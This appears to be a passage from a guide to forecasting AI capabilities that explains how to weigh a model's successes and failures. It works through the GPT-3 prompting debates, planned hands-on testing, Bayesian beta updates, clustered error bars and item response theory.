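The formula works the same way for failures. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts, because 1 − 0.95^50 is about 0.92. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is equally likely to succeed 95% or 50% of the time. One failure on a single attempt favours the lower rate by 10 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to 91%. One failure that a critic picked from 50 attempts favours the lower rate by only 1.08 to 1 and raises its probability to 52%.

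Critics can collect failures much more easily when a model is popular. A model that handles a million requests a day and gets 99.9% of them right still fails a thousand times a day, which is enough for a long list of mistakes. The critic's prompts also matter. In 2020, people argued over whether GPT-3's published failures reflected the model or the way its critics had prompted it.

Researchers can make the same mistake as the reader of such a collection. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that specialists in language technology often described the best systems as much less capable than they were. He called this *underclaiming* and thought it was partly a reaction to hype.

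One of Bowman's criticisms concerns adversarial test sets. To make one, people write questions while interacting with a model and keep those it gets wrong. The model then scores zero on the finished test, and similar models probably do badly too. Bowman points out that this will happen to any model that ever makes a mistake, so the zero can't be used to judge how able the model is. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built this way from their own answers, since some accepted answers are matters of judgment and people sometimes disagree with them. Yet he found papers that cited low scores on such tests as evidence that language models could not handle negation or numerical reasoning, without mentioning how researchers had collected the questions.

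Other failures were out of date. In 2017, Jia and Liang fooled reading-comprehension systems by automatically adding text that did not fool people. On the harder of their two tests, the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same test, roughly halving the errors, but researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing existing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half looked only at BERT, which came out in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design, DeBERTa, scored 96%.

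Bowman raised a related complaint about arguments from principle. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted this if "meaning" refers to the link between language and the world outside it. But a system could translate very well without learning meaning in that sense, so the argument gives a forecaster no reason to expect bad translations. Bowman found later papers that cited the argument as if it gave such a reason.

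Some researchers may play down a system's abilities because they hope to discourage harmful uses. Bowman expected this to backfire, because a company that sees its system working well will stop trusting people who insist that it can't work, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. He also worried that underclaiming would leave people unprepared for the effects of more capable systems.

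Bowman selected much of his evidence. He quotes several papers that misuse negative results but does not count those that cite the same results properly, so his examples show that underclaiming happened but not how often. The ten conference papers are a random sample, but a small one, and they show a delay in research more than false claims. Bowman himself thought hype was still a real problem, probably worst in company publicity and the media.

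Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a model like it. This remedy works well even if underclaiming is rare. He deliberately asked for these details only with failures, because developers try to keep whatever an earlier model could do and fix what it could not. A success from two years ago is therefore likely to hold for today's models, while a failure of the same age may no longer occur.

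## Running a hands-on session with a new model

A forecaster who tries a model herself doesn't have to guess how the examples were chosen, because she picks them. She can still mislead herself by following up results that look exciting, retrying prompts that disappointed her, and remembering the best answers. A written plan makes all three less likely.

### A plan for an afternoon

The timetable forecaster has forecast how well the model will read 20 scanned pages, with one attempt at each. She tests it on those pages first, under the rules she wrote down, because anything she learned from playing with the model could tempt her to bend the rules. She then spends about three hours finding out what else the model can do for her.

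Before the release, she listed 30 tasks from her own work, such as reading a handwritten timetable, spotting a misprinted departure time and finding the fastest way between two villages in 1911. For each one she wrote down what would count as a pass and how likely she thought a pass was. The rest of her plan looks like this:

| What she does | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Draws 12 of the 30 tasks at random | Drifting towards whatever the model has just done well or badly |
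| Takes four of the 12 from tasks she expects it to fail | Never reaching the limit of what it can do |
| Uses documents and questions that have never been online | Mistaking a memorised answer for an ability |
| Runs each prompt three times, in a new conversation each time | Taking one lucky or unlucky answer for the usual result |
| Writes each task in two different wordings | Confusing the effect of a prompt with the ability of the model |
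| Gives the previous model the same prompts | Crediting the new model with something the old one could already do |
| Asks a colleague to remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before she marks them | Marking the newer model more generously |
| Saves every answer, with its prompt and settings | Remembering only the striking ones |

The plan produces 72 answers from each model. Marking all 144 at a minute each takes her nearly two and a half hours. If she has less time, she should cut repeats before tasks, since three answers to one prompt all share that task's peculiarities.

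If a forecaster tries only easy tasks, the old and new models might both pass them all, and she would learn neither where the new one fails nor whether it has improved. A pass on a task she gave a 10% chance should also change her mind far more than a pass on one she gave 95%. She should count the hard tasks separately, because the overall pass rate depends on how many of them she included.

Fresh material matters most when the existing questions have become well known. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) returned to questions that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had got wrong that January, to see whether OpenAI's labelers (people who help to correct a model's answers) had fixed them. Whether or not they had, a company can train a model on any question that people discuss online, so a question that an earlier model famously got wrong is a poor test of later models.

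The same writer had asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got four confident answers that contradicted one another. Someone who asked only once would have formed a firm but misleading idea of how GPT-3 answers that question. Repeats also help when comparing prompts. For *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about fiction, the writer generated story openings from four slightly different prompts, running each five times. With one run of each, a reader could not have told whether a better story came from a better prompt or from chance.

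Hiding the models' names works imperfectly, since a regular user may recognise a model by its style. It helps most with answers that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, where a marker's expectations can affect the mark most. The saved answers also supply the counts from which she can later calculate her update.

### The dispute over GPT-3

The 2020 argument over GPT-3's failures shows why a session needs more than one wording of each question. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so to get an answer, a user usually gave it sample questions and answers followed by the new question.

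In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker describes a session in which he used five sample questions that OpenAI suggested as a default. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and named the city in the northwest corner of Ohio. It got four of five weight comparisons right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker then asked nonsense questions, which it answered just as readily. Its answers were that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

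All five sample questions were sensible and had direct answers, so a direct answer was the most likely continuation of the document, even after a silly question. GPT-3 would probably have responded much the same way whether or not it could tell sense from nonsense, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities was close to 1.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI changed the prompt to describe a conversation in which an AI answers normal questions but says "yo be real" to nonsense, and he added two examples. GPT-3 then rejected nonsense questions. Cammarata had not tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky, so *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* ran a larger test with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 correctly identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones.

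This shows that Lacker's prompt had concealed an ability, but it was less impressive than those scores suggest. GPT-3 first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. The writer noticed that both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and counted the question as a success when GPT-3 then answered it. The 36 sensible questions also leave out eight that closely resembled the nonsense examples in the prompt. GPT-3 wrongly rejected six of those eight, so it was relying partly on a question's resemblance to the examples. For instance, it rejected the question of where people learn to play piano after the prompt had given a nonsense question about where rocks learn to play piano.

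Lacker himself warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt. He linked to Cammarata's prompt and to work by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had got GPT-3 to express uncertainty and to keep track of a series of operations, such as putting objects into a box and taking them out. GPT-3 had done badly at both with Lacker's default prompt.

A participant in the online discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) quoted Gwern's July 2020 maxim that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," where sampling means generating outputs from a model. Gwern added that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt or different settings eventually worked.

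One important setting was *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature 0, GPT-3 always chose the most probable word. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* pointed out that this could produce the same wrong answer every time, even when other settings would nearly always give the right one. Suppose GPT-3 gives a 40% probability to a word that begins a wrong answer and 20% to each of three words that begin different phrasings of the right one. At temperature 0 it will be wrong every time, although the right answer has a total probability of 60%. Repeating the prompt at temperature 0 gives the same answer, so a forecaster learns nothing new from the repeats.

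In August 2020, Marcus and Davis reported in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 had major problems with every kind of reasoning they tested. OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. They published all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), judging 71 of the answers reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed.

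Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the tests to be hard, and had first tried them in AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every test that the game handled reasonably and kept no record of those, so the number is unknown. But they disclosed the selection rule and printed every answer that followed, so other people could check their work.

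The printed answers show that one run of a prompt could establish little. Summers-Stay ran most prompts once at temperature 0 and once at a higher temperature. When a prompt said that a child's mother was in Barcelona and the father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth, GPT-3 correctly placed the birth in Barcelona at temperature 0 but placed it in Tokyo at the higher temperature. On a prompt about a dining table too wide for a doorway, the higher temperature gave the better answer, which was to take the table apart. At temperature 0, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half.

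The marking was debatable as well. One prompt described a diner with no spoon trying to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the premise was already unrealistic, and the prompt didn't specify whether the continuation had to be realistic. A pass criterion written beforehand would have made clear whether this answer was a failure, or shown that the task was too vague to use.

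Two years later, Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) by running all 80 prompts, excluding duplicates. The newer version succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found its answers less bizarre and less likely to wander off the subject, but their strict marking mostly didn't reflect this improvement.

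Davis and Marcus objected that someone who retests only old failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose two versions are equally good, and each has an even chance of success on every prompt. The second version will succeed on about half of the first version's failures, though nothing has improved. The newer version also failed where the old one had succeeded. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs on a log, but the newer version counted five. To compare two models fairly, a forecaster has to give both of them every task, including those the old model passed.

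Davis returned to the nonsense questions that June, after the LessWrong user rictic claimed that a "yo be real" prompt let GPT-3 separate sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He rewrote the prompt to allow a third reply, "I don't know", added three examples, and published every question he tried with it.

GPT-3 called it nonsense to ask whether there are as many muses as planets, an odd but meaningful question. It replied "I don't know" when Davis asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. When it did give an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that it was probably telling the three kinds of question apart better than chance, but not reliably. He printed all of these runs, so readers did not have to wonder how many successes he had left out. He also ran some of the questions with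 rictic's exact prompt, but only summarised those results.

### How much a failure counts

Gwern's maxim is a good corrective for someone who concludes that a model cannot do something after a single prompt gets a bad answer. But it gives too much weight to successes and too little to failures.

A model can succeed by luck. Davis asked GPT-3 whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, and it correctly said yes. It also said yes when he asked about 7 April, so its first answer no longer looked like knowledge. Retrying a question makes a lucky success more likely. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has about a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

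A model can also succeed from memory, as when it completes a puzzle whose solution appears on many websites. That proves it has some knowledge, but a forecaster usually wants to know whether it can solve a puzzle it has not seen. The maxim works best when the task is new and almost impossible to get right by guessing, such as transcribing an unpublished handwritten page.

Failures can never strictly prove that a model lacks an ability, but they can greatly lower a forecaster's probability that it has one. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can find misprints in timetables. She expects any reasonable new wording of the prompt to bring out the ability 40% of the time if the model has it, and never if it doesn't. One failed wording lowers her probability from 50% to 38%, and five lower it to about 7%.

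That calculation assumes the wordings fail independently. If all five came with the same blurred scan, their failures would be little more evidence than one failure. Trying an easier version of the task is a useful check. If the model reads clean printed pages through the same app but never a handwritten one, she can mostly rule out a fault in the app or in her way of asking.

*Some more GPT-3 Experiments* includes a failure that persisted after some rewording. Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. In a reworded version, he specified alive "in the literal sense of eating grass and giving milk" and added an instruction to think step by step, a common way to improve such models' reasoning. The answer covered burial and decomposition and ended with resurrection on Judgment Day. A failure on both versions is better evidence of a weakness than a failure on a single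 plain question would have been. But both share the flaw in Lacker's prompt, because they assumed that the cow would live again and didn't invite GPT-3 to object.

Some critics of language models are as suspicious of a model's successes as Gwern was of its failures. Because people readily see a mind behind fluent text, these critics conclude that a model's behaviour is no evidence of general cognitive abilities unless there is a theoretical reason to expect them, such as *symbol grounding*, a connection between a system's words and the things they refer to. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, finds this rule in arguments by Marcus and by Bender and Koller, and uses probability theory to argue against it.

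He begins with a crude version of the rule, under which failures lower the probability of an ability and successes never raise it. This is inconsistent because the possible forecasts after a test must average out to the forecast before it, as they did in the mirror example, so if a failure would lower the estimate, a success must raise it. The same objection applies to anyone who uses Gwern's maxim as a rule for updating and so becomes more confident after a success but no less confident after a failure.

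The more careful version says that success and failure leave the probability of the ability unchanged until one knows whether the theoretical feature is present. Once that is known, success makes the ability more likely and failure makes it less likely. It also says that, after a success, the ability is more likely if the feature is present. Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all of this must think the feature *more* probable after a failure than after a success. These invented numbers for language understanding follow the rule:

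| | Probability of understanding if symbols are grounded | Probability of understanding if they are not | Probability that symbols are grounded | Overall probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a success | 90% | 30% | 20% | 42% |
| After a failure | 70% | 10% | 53% | 42% |

Success raises the probability of understanding in both of the first two columns, so the overall figure can stay at 42% only if the probability of grounding falls after a success. By this reasoning, a dustbin's failure to answer questions makes it a better candidate for symbol grounding, which Rushing rightly calls absurd.

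Rushing also rejects a milder rule, which treats behaviour as very weak evidence instead of none. His case against this rule is less convincing. A sceptic may think that grounding is rare and that success without it means almost nothing. She can then raise her estimate only slightly after a success without contradicting herself, while still thinking grounding more likely after a success than after a failure.

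Rushing recommends considering the different ways a model could have produced a behaviour, how likely each one is, and what each would lead one to expect. If the timetable forecaster gets a correct route between two villages, the model may have worked it out from the timetable, copied it from a railway history website or guessed the only line in the area. If it were copying or guessing, it would be unlikely to give a correct route from a timetable that she had altered by hand. Rushing adds that surprising behaviour should change people's theories about how a model works, as well as their view of what it can do.

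### One model, two harnesses

In 2020, outsiders could adjust little beyond prompts and temperature. Testers now also have to choose a harness, which can change the result even with the same model. There is a hint of this in the tests by Marcus and Davis, who kept only those that AI Dungeon did not handle reasonably. When Summers-Stay ran the 157 tests on GPT-3 outside the game, it gave reasonable answers to 71. The game's software and settings may explain part of the difference, but so may chance or a different version of GPT-3.

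Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles in a plain harness that is the same for every company's models, and 90% in one its developer built to help it keep track of its earlier moves. Someone who saw only the first result could underestimate the model. The 60% is the fairer figure for comparing it with other models in the plain harness, while the 90% is more relevant to forecasting what it can do for customers who have the developer's software. Both scores depend on the setup, and the gap between them is not progress over time.

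The timetable forecaster should therefore record which app she used, which tools it had and the model's effort setting. She should also run the previous model in the same app, if it is still available there. Otherwise, she could mistake a better search tool for a better model. The comparison can still mislead if the company designed the app around the new model, because the old one may do worse there than it did when it was current.

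She may also want to know what the model can do with more help. After the planned runs, she can spend half an hour rewriting the prompts that failed, and record those results separately. When she finds a wording that works, she should try it on a new example of the same task, because a prompt adjusted until it gets one question right may not help with the next, as the hard-drive question shows. She should give the old model the same extra half-hour. Otherwise, the comparison will reflect her extra effort on the new model.

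### Preferences and ability

Most people's sessions are less organised than this. *From Feelings to Metrics*, by Itay Itzhak and colleagues, surveyed 51 volunteers about vibe-testing. Of these, 82% had done it, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their work.

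The volunteers came from social media, only 6% were non-technical, and 92% used AI tools every day, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary users. The 86% is also hard to interpret. A model may feel better or worse than its scores because benchmarks miss qualities that matter in daily work, or because the user got a few lucky or unlucky answers.

Itzhak and colleagues then built an automated version of vibe-testing to test whether how a user asks and judges could change which model was rated higher. They took 100 programming problems from each of two standard collections and invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. Language models rewrote the problems as each user might phrase them. Other runs used the original wording or a neutral paraphrase that added nothing about the user.

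Two models each gave one answer to every problem. If only one answer worked, it won. Otherwise, language models judged both answers on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by what that user cared about. The judges saw each pair in both orders to reduce any bias from the order.

One contest was between GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. The figures show the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won on one of the two collections:

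| User | Original wording | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The neutral paraphrases changed little, so rewording alone does not explain the beginner's jump from 0.03 to 0.77. When the researchers read the answers, they found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. With the original wording, the judges applied a beginner's preferences, but the prompt did not indicate that a beginner was asking. GPT-OSS-20B's usual style happened to suit that reader, and GPT-5.1 did much better once the prompt included the reader's preferences.

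Personalising did not always help the stronger model. GPT-5.1's share fell from 0.91 to 0.58 for the advanced developer. In a comparison between two Qwen models, the beginner's result stayed at 0.54.

Language models did much of the judging, which limits how far anyone can trust these figures. GPT-5.1 was one of the three judges in a comparison that included it, and it also wrote personalised prompts. GPT-OSS-20B was also both a judge and one of the models compared. The results were mostly similar when a Qwen model wrote the prompts instead, but that does not fix the problem with the judges.

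Itzhak and colleagues asked six graduate students to check a sample of 32 comparisons. The students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on comparisons that used the original wording. That probably overstates the usual agreement, since the sample included only comparisons on which at least two judges had agreed. Agreement was lower on the eight comparisons with personalised prompts, and the researchers call that part of the check inconclusive. The 0.77 may therefore partly reflect the kinds of answer that language models tend to pick. The personalised prompts also changed length, context, constraints and style at once, and the experiment covered only single requests for code.

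Even with perfect judges, a rise from 0.03 to 0.77 would not mean that GPT-5.1 had become 25 times better at programming, because an answer could win on clarity or tone when both programs worked. The timetable forecaster can avoid this confusion by giving each answer two marks, one for whether it met the pass criterion and one for how much she liked it. She should use the first to estimate the success rate. She may use the second to choose which model to pay for, but she should expect it to change when she tells the model more about what she wants.

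## Calculating the update from a small number of tries

A hands-on session gives a forecaster a count, such as seven passes in ten tries. To turn the count into a forecast, she has to combine it with what she expected beforehand and allow for tries that were nearly repeats of one another.

Suppose a bookkeeper wants to know whether a new model will turn a folder of scanned receipts into a correct expense sheet, meaning one in which every date, amount and category is right. Doing a folder by hand takes her 30 minutes. Checking the model's sheet takes 10, and if she finds a mistake, she does the folder by hand. If the model's success rate is p, using it takes her an average of 10 + 30 × (1 − p) minutes per folder. That is less than 30 only if p is above one third, so she wants to know whether her estimate of p is above that.

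### Adding real tries to imagined ones

The earlier examples used only two or three possible success rates. The rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and the *beta distribution* is a convenient way to spread probability over that range. Its two parameters work like counts of earlier successes and failures. The bookkeeper chooses Beta(2, 8), as if she had already seen two successes and eight failures. The mean is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%, and the probability of a success rate above one half is only 2%.

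She then tries the model on ten folders, and seven sheets pass. If the success rate is θ, the prior density is proportional to θ^(2−1) × (1 − θ)^(8−1), and the probability of seven successes and three failures is proportional to θ^7 × (1 − θ)^3. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

θ × (1 − θ)^7 × θ^7 × (1 − θ)^3 = θ^8 × (1 − θ)^10.

This is the density of Beta(9, 11), apart from a constant. She could have skipped the algebra by adding seven to the first parameter and three to the second. The new mean is 9 ÷ 20, or 45%, and the probability that the rate is above one half is now 32%.

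The 45% is halfway between her original 20% and the 70% she observed, because she gave her prior the weight of ten tries and then made ten real ones. Beta(1, 4) and Beta(20, 80) also have means of 20%, but the same results would have raised the first to 53% and the second only to 25%. The total of the two parameters therefore sets how many real tries count as much as her prior.

If the previous model passed eight folders out of 40, she can keep the 20% rate but should give it a smaller total than the 40 in Beta(8, 32), because those tries were of a different model. A person with no view might choose Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a proposal for scoring language models with Bayesian estimates, allows either a uniform prior or one built from earlier evidence about the model.

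The addition is only correct if she counted every try, with nobody selecting the ones she saw, and if the tries were independent.

### Ten runs on two folders

Suppose the bookkeeper had only two folders and ran the model five times on each. The model passed all five times on one folder and twice on the other. That is still seven out of ten, but much of the result depends on which two folders she happened to have.

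Statisticians describe this with a correlation, here called ρ. If ρ is 1, every run on a folder gives the same result, so the second run adds nothing. If ρ is 0, runs on the same folder are no more alike than runs on different ones. With m runs per folder, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tries by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With five runs per folder and a correlation of 0.6, this is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. Her ten runs are worth about 10 ÷ 3.4 = 2.9 independent tries. Keeping the pass rate at 70%, she adds about 2.1 successes and 0.9 failures to Beta(2, 8). The mean drops from 45%, which was comfortably above her break-even point, to 31%, which is just under it.

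Scaling down the counts is a shortcut. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes a fuller model for grouped questions, in which each group's success rate is drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate. With the bookkeeper's prior and a correlation of 0.6, that model gives about 32%, so the shortcut introduces little error here.

The assumed value of 0.6 is plausible. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured this correlation in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* by running AI agents 64 times on most of their questions. On FRAMES, where the agent has to find and combine facts from several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71 across models. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. GPT-4o had the lowest value on the hardest questions, where it succeeded 6.6% of the time. GPT-5 had a value of 0.63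 on the same questions.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as good news, since it means that an agent behaves consistently. For someone estimating a success rate, it also means that reruns are less informative. They give the variance of the average over n tasks with T runs each as

σ_b² ÷ n + σ_w² ÷ (n × T),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. If the total number of runs is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only more tasks can reduce the first. At a correlation of 0.6, three different folders with one run each would have told the bookkeeper slightly more than her ten runs on two. Even a thousand runs on each of the two would be worth only about 3.3 independent tries.

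She would learn a lot about those two folders. *New Report*, which NIST, the American standards agency, published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Reruns help the bookkeeper estimate benchmark accuracy, but she needs to know generalized accuracy because next month's folders will be different.

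New folders can also be too similar to one another. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a small model answer sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of scores between sets was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation between variants was about 0.74, so the design effect formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8. On problems that Qiu had held back for checking, it grew by a factor of 3.5. The prediction was too low because the formula doesn't account for how large a share of the available templates went into each set of 100 different templates. After allowing for this, Qiu predicted the increase almost exactly.

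Correlation was far lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects. For a typical system, results on tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Ten folders from one client, all with till receipts from the same supermarket, might resemble either case. The bookkeeper can avoid guessing which by taking folders from different clients.

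### Limits from ten tries

If all ten sheets fail, the model might still be worth using later with a better prompt. A common way to bound its current success rate is the exact one-sided 95% limit, which is the rate at which a result this extreme would have only a 5% chance. If the tries are independent, the limit after ten failures comes from (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so the success rate could still be as high as 26%. After ten successes, the equation is p^10 = 0.05, and the rate could be as low as 74%.

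The first limit, 26%, would be enough for the bookkeeper because it is below her break-even point. She could stop after ten failures on ten varied folders and go back to doing the work by hand. Ten failures on just two folders would be much weaker evidence. If she treats them as 2.9 tries, the limit rises to about 64%.

It is easier to read too much into ten successes. Suppose she wants to stop checking the sheets altogether and would accept one wrong sheet in 100. A model with a 99% success rate passes ten folders in a row 90% of the time, and a model with a 90% success rate does so 35% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 2.6, although the second model would give her ten times as many wrong sheets. To raise the lower limit to 99%, she would need 299 independent tries with no failures. With one failure, she would need 473 tries in all.

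At 30 folders a month, the first of those would take her ten months, and the company may well have replaced the model by then. She would also have to mark the sheets almost perfectly, since even a few overlooked mistakes could hide the failures she is trying to count. Keeping a check in place, such as comparing each sheet's total with the bank statement, is usually easier than establishing from one's own tries that a model is 99% reliable.

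A 95% limit comes from a method that gives a wrong limit no more than one time in 20. It takes no account of what the bookkeeper knew beforehand, so it doesn't mean that this particular limit has a 95% probability of being right. If she started from Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 20%, ten independent successes would give her Beta(12, 8), which has a mean of 60%. If that seems much too low after ten perfect sheets, she probably held her original 20% less firmly than she claimed.

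### Error bars on test scores

People who publish test results face the same problem with larger numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complains that they often put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be chance. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set. For pass-or-fail questions, the *standard error* of a score p on n questions is then

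√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed.

When questions come in groups, Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which estimate the grouping's effect from the results. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error about three times as large, 1.34 points instead of 0.44. He also suggests collecting several answers to each question. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers,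 because this can turn random variation between runs into fixed differences between questions, which averaging over reruns can't remove.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the need for error bars but object to the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Its weakness is easy to see with ten tries. If all ten pass, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. These are two-sided 95% intervals for independent tries:

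| Method | Seven out of ten | Ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 42% to 98% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson ("exact") | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% |
| Beta distribution, starting from Beta(1, 1) | 39% to 89% | 72% to 100% |

In simulations with 3 to 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also did badly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or beta interval over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. Their main simulations somewhat favoured the beta method because they drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that it assumes. When they drew the rates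 from other distributions, the beta method generally still did no worse than the central limit theorem.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also warns against using the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. His software, evalstats, chooses a method to suit the data and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That rule is sensible for a published comparison, but the bookkeeper still has to decide what to do next month, and a forecast that openly relies on her prior is better than none. Arawjo also warns that statistical tests run directly on an AI judge's marks can produce false findings, even when the judge seems to agree well with people. This applies to the bookkeeper if she asks a second model to check the sheets. He recommends having people mark a subset and using those marks to correct for the judge's bias.

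Miller recommends comparing two models by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each. Suppose the previous model passed four of ten folders, and the new one passed the same four plus three more. The seven folders where they had the same result don't help show which model is better. The new model did better on all three of the others, which would happen one time in eight if both were equally good. This is weak evidence of progress.

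Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. He calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. (He seems to have made an arithmetic error, since the correlation of 0.5 he assumes between the models' scores gives about 730.) On similar assumptions, ten tasks with one answer from each model could reliably detect only differences of nearly 60 points or more. An afternoon's session can therefore show that a model can now do something it could hardly do before, but it can't tell two close competitors apart.

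### Tasks that separate weak models from strong ones

Precision also depends on which tasks a person chooses. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, gives each question its own difficulty and its own *discrimination*, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) writes the common two-parameter version as

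probability of success = σ(a × (θ − b)),

where θ is now the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a is its discrimination. This is the logistic formula used earlier to project a model's score, applied to a single task.

Suppose the bookkeeper wants to know whether a model is weak (θ = −1) or strong (θ = 1). These invented folders show how much each could tell her:

| Folder | b | a | Weak model passes | Strong model passes | A pass favours "strong" by | A failure favours "weak" by |
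|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean supermarket receipts | −4 | 1 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 | 7.1 |
| Two currencies and a refund | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Faded, handwritten slips | 5 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 7.3 | 1.02 |
| Expenses that fit two categories equally well | 0 | 0.3 | 43% | 57% | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The folder with two currencies is by far the most useful, because either result changes her odds substantially. A failure on the supermarket receipts or a pass on the faded slips would be just as informative, but she will rarely see either. She learns almost nothing from the ambiguous folder, despite its middling difficulty, because passing it depends mainly on whether the model chooses the category she had in mind. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) suggests that, for a similar reason, giving less weight to questions with low discrimination may reduce the harm from wrong answer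 keys.

Real questions differ this much. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the method to tests of whether models respond safely and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each of eight benchmarks. Hard questions aren't always the most discriminating. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the mathematics subjects with the lowest discrimination in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were relatively difficult, while high school government and politics was among the subjects that separated the models best. That result depends on which models took the test.

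The bookkeeper can't estimate these numbers from two models and a dozen folders. Her guesses may be unreliable too, since NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels on one science test were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 models. A better guide is how the last few models did on the same folders. If each newer model passed a folder more often than the one before, that folder probably discriminates well.

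She still needs randomly drawn folders for the decision about time saved, because the pass rate on folders chosen to discriminate between hypotheses won't match the pass rate on her ordinary work.

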